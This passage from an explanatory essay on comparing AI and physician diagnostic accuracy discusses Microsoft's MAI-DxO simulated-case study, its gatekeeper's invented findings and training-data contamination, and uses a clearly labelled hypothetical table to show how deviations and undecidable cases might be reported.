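Each side can request any finding available to the other. They may still finish with different information because they make different requests, so choosing good questions is part of the skill being tested. In one case, a patient had weak legs, frequent falls, bleeding gums and missing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, investigated nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO identified the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

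An evaluator could separate asking questions from reasoning by giving the doctors the findings that the AI collected and giving the AI the findings that the doctors collected.

A simulated case removes much of what a doctor would normally notice without asking, such as a grey face, a limp or a worried relative. The doctor can't examine the patient, and instead reads examination findings that someone else has already put into clinical language. The doctor also can't send the patient home and see how they are next week.

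The gatekeeper invents some of the findings. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain that the gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available" when a test was not in the published case. That reply hinted that the request was on the wrong track, so they had the gatekeeper generate a realistic result consistent with the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged 8 as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so its invented results may be less misleading than real ones can be.

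The AI may also have had hidden information if some of the published cases were in its training data. In the 2025 version, the researchers set aside the 56 newest cases partly to check for this.

Doctors in that version scored 20%. Access to reference materials may explain part of the rise to 36%. If so, a doctor's score depends partly on what the evaluator allows them to use.

The simulation gives strong evidence that the AI is better at diagnosing difficult cases from written findings. It cannot show how often doctors notice something at the bedside that the record lacks, because every relevant finding is either in the gatekeeper's file or invented to match it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study also did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

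The three studies cover different parts of the matched-information design:

| | Humans, limited information | Humans, added information | AI, limited information | AI, added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | X-ray | X-ray and history | X-ray | Not tested |
| Zeltzer and colleagues | Not tested | Questionnaire, records and video visit | Questionnaire and records | Not tested |
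| Microsoft's study | Written findings on request | Not tested | Written findings on request | Not tested |

None of them shows how well the AI would have done with what doctors learn from a history or a visit.

### What to report

Whatever the design, readers need to know how many deviations there were, what the evaluator could establish about them and what each side could see. This is how an evaluator might report an invented comparison:

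| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases compared | 1,000 |
| Deviations, without recording errors or cases outside the rule's scope | 120 |
| Explained: the evidence supports the human's choice | 50 (42%) |
| Unexplained: there is enough evidence, and it supports the rule | 40 (33%) |
| Undecidable: there is too little evidence | 30 (25%) |
| What the human could see | The full file and the patient, but not the AI's answer |
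| What the AI could see | Nine measurements |
| If every undecidable case favours the human | Human right in 40 more cases than the AI |
| If every undecidable case favours the rule | Human right in 20 fewer cases than the AI |

If all 30 undecidable deviations were right, the human made 80 correct decisions and the AI 40; if all 30 were wrong, the human made 50 and the AI 70. The result is therefore uncertain, and the human is ahead only if more than 10 of the 30 were right. If there were fewer than 10 undecidable deviations, and the same numbers of explained and unexplained ones, the human would be ahead under either assumption.

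If many cases are undecidable, the extremes may be too far apart to be useful. The evaluator can then add a narrower range based on a stated limit on hidden information, such as Γ, but should still report the extremes. The evaluator should also report separately any deviations that reflect a patient's wishes.

The virtual clinic study reported much of this but had no category for undecidable cases. The AI did better in about 96 visits and the doctors in about 52, so reversing 22 of the verdicts that favoured the AI would produce a tie. In 114 of the disagreements, the first two reviewers' scores differed enough to require a third reviewer, so it would help to know how many verdicts remained in doubt.

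The evaluator should define the categories before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to reclassify doubtful cases until the verdict looks firm. Agarwal and colleagues registered their plan in advance. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, lists the main outcomes as errors in the radiologists' probabilities and incorrect recommendations for treatment or follow-up. An evaluator comparing human and AI decisions could register the definition of an explained deviation in the same way.
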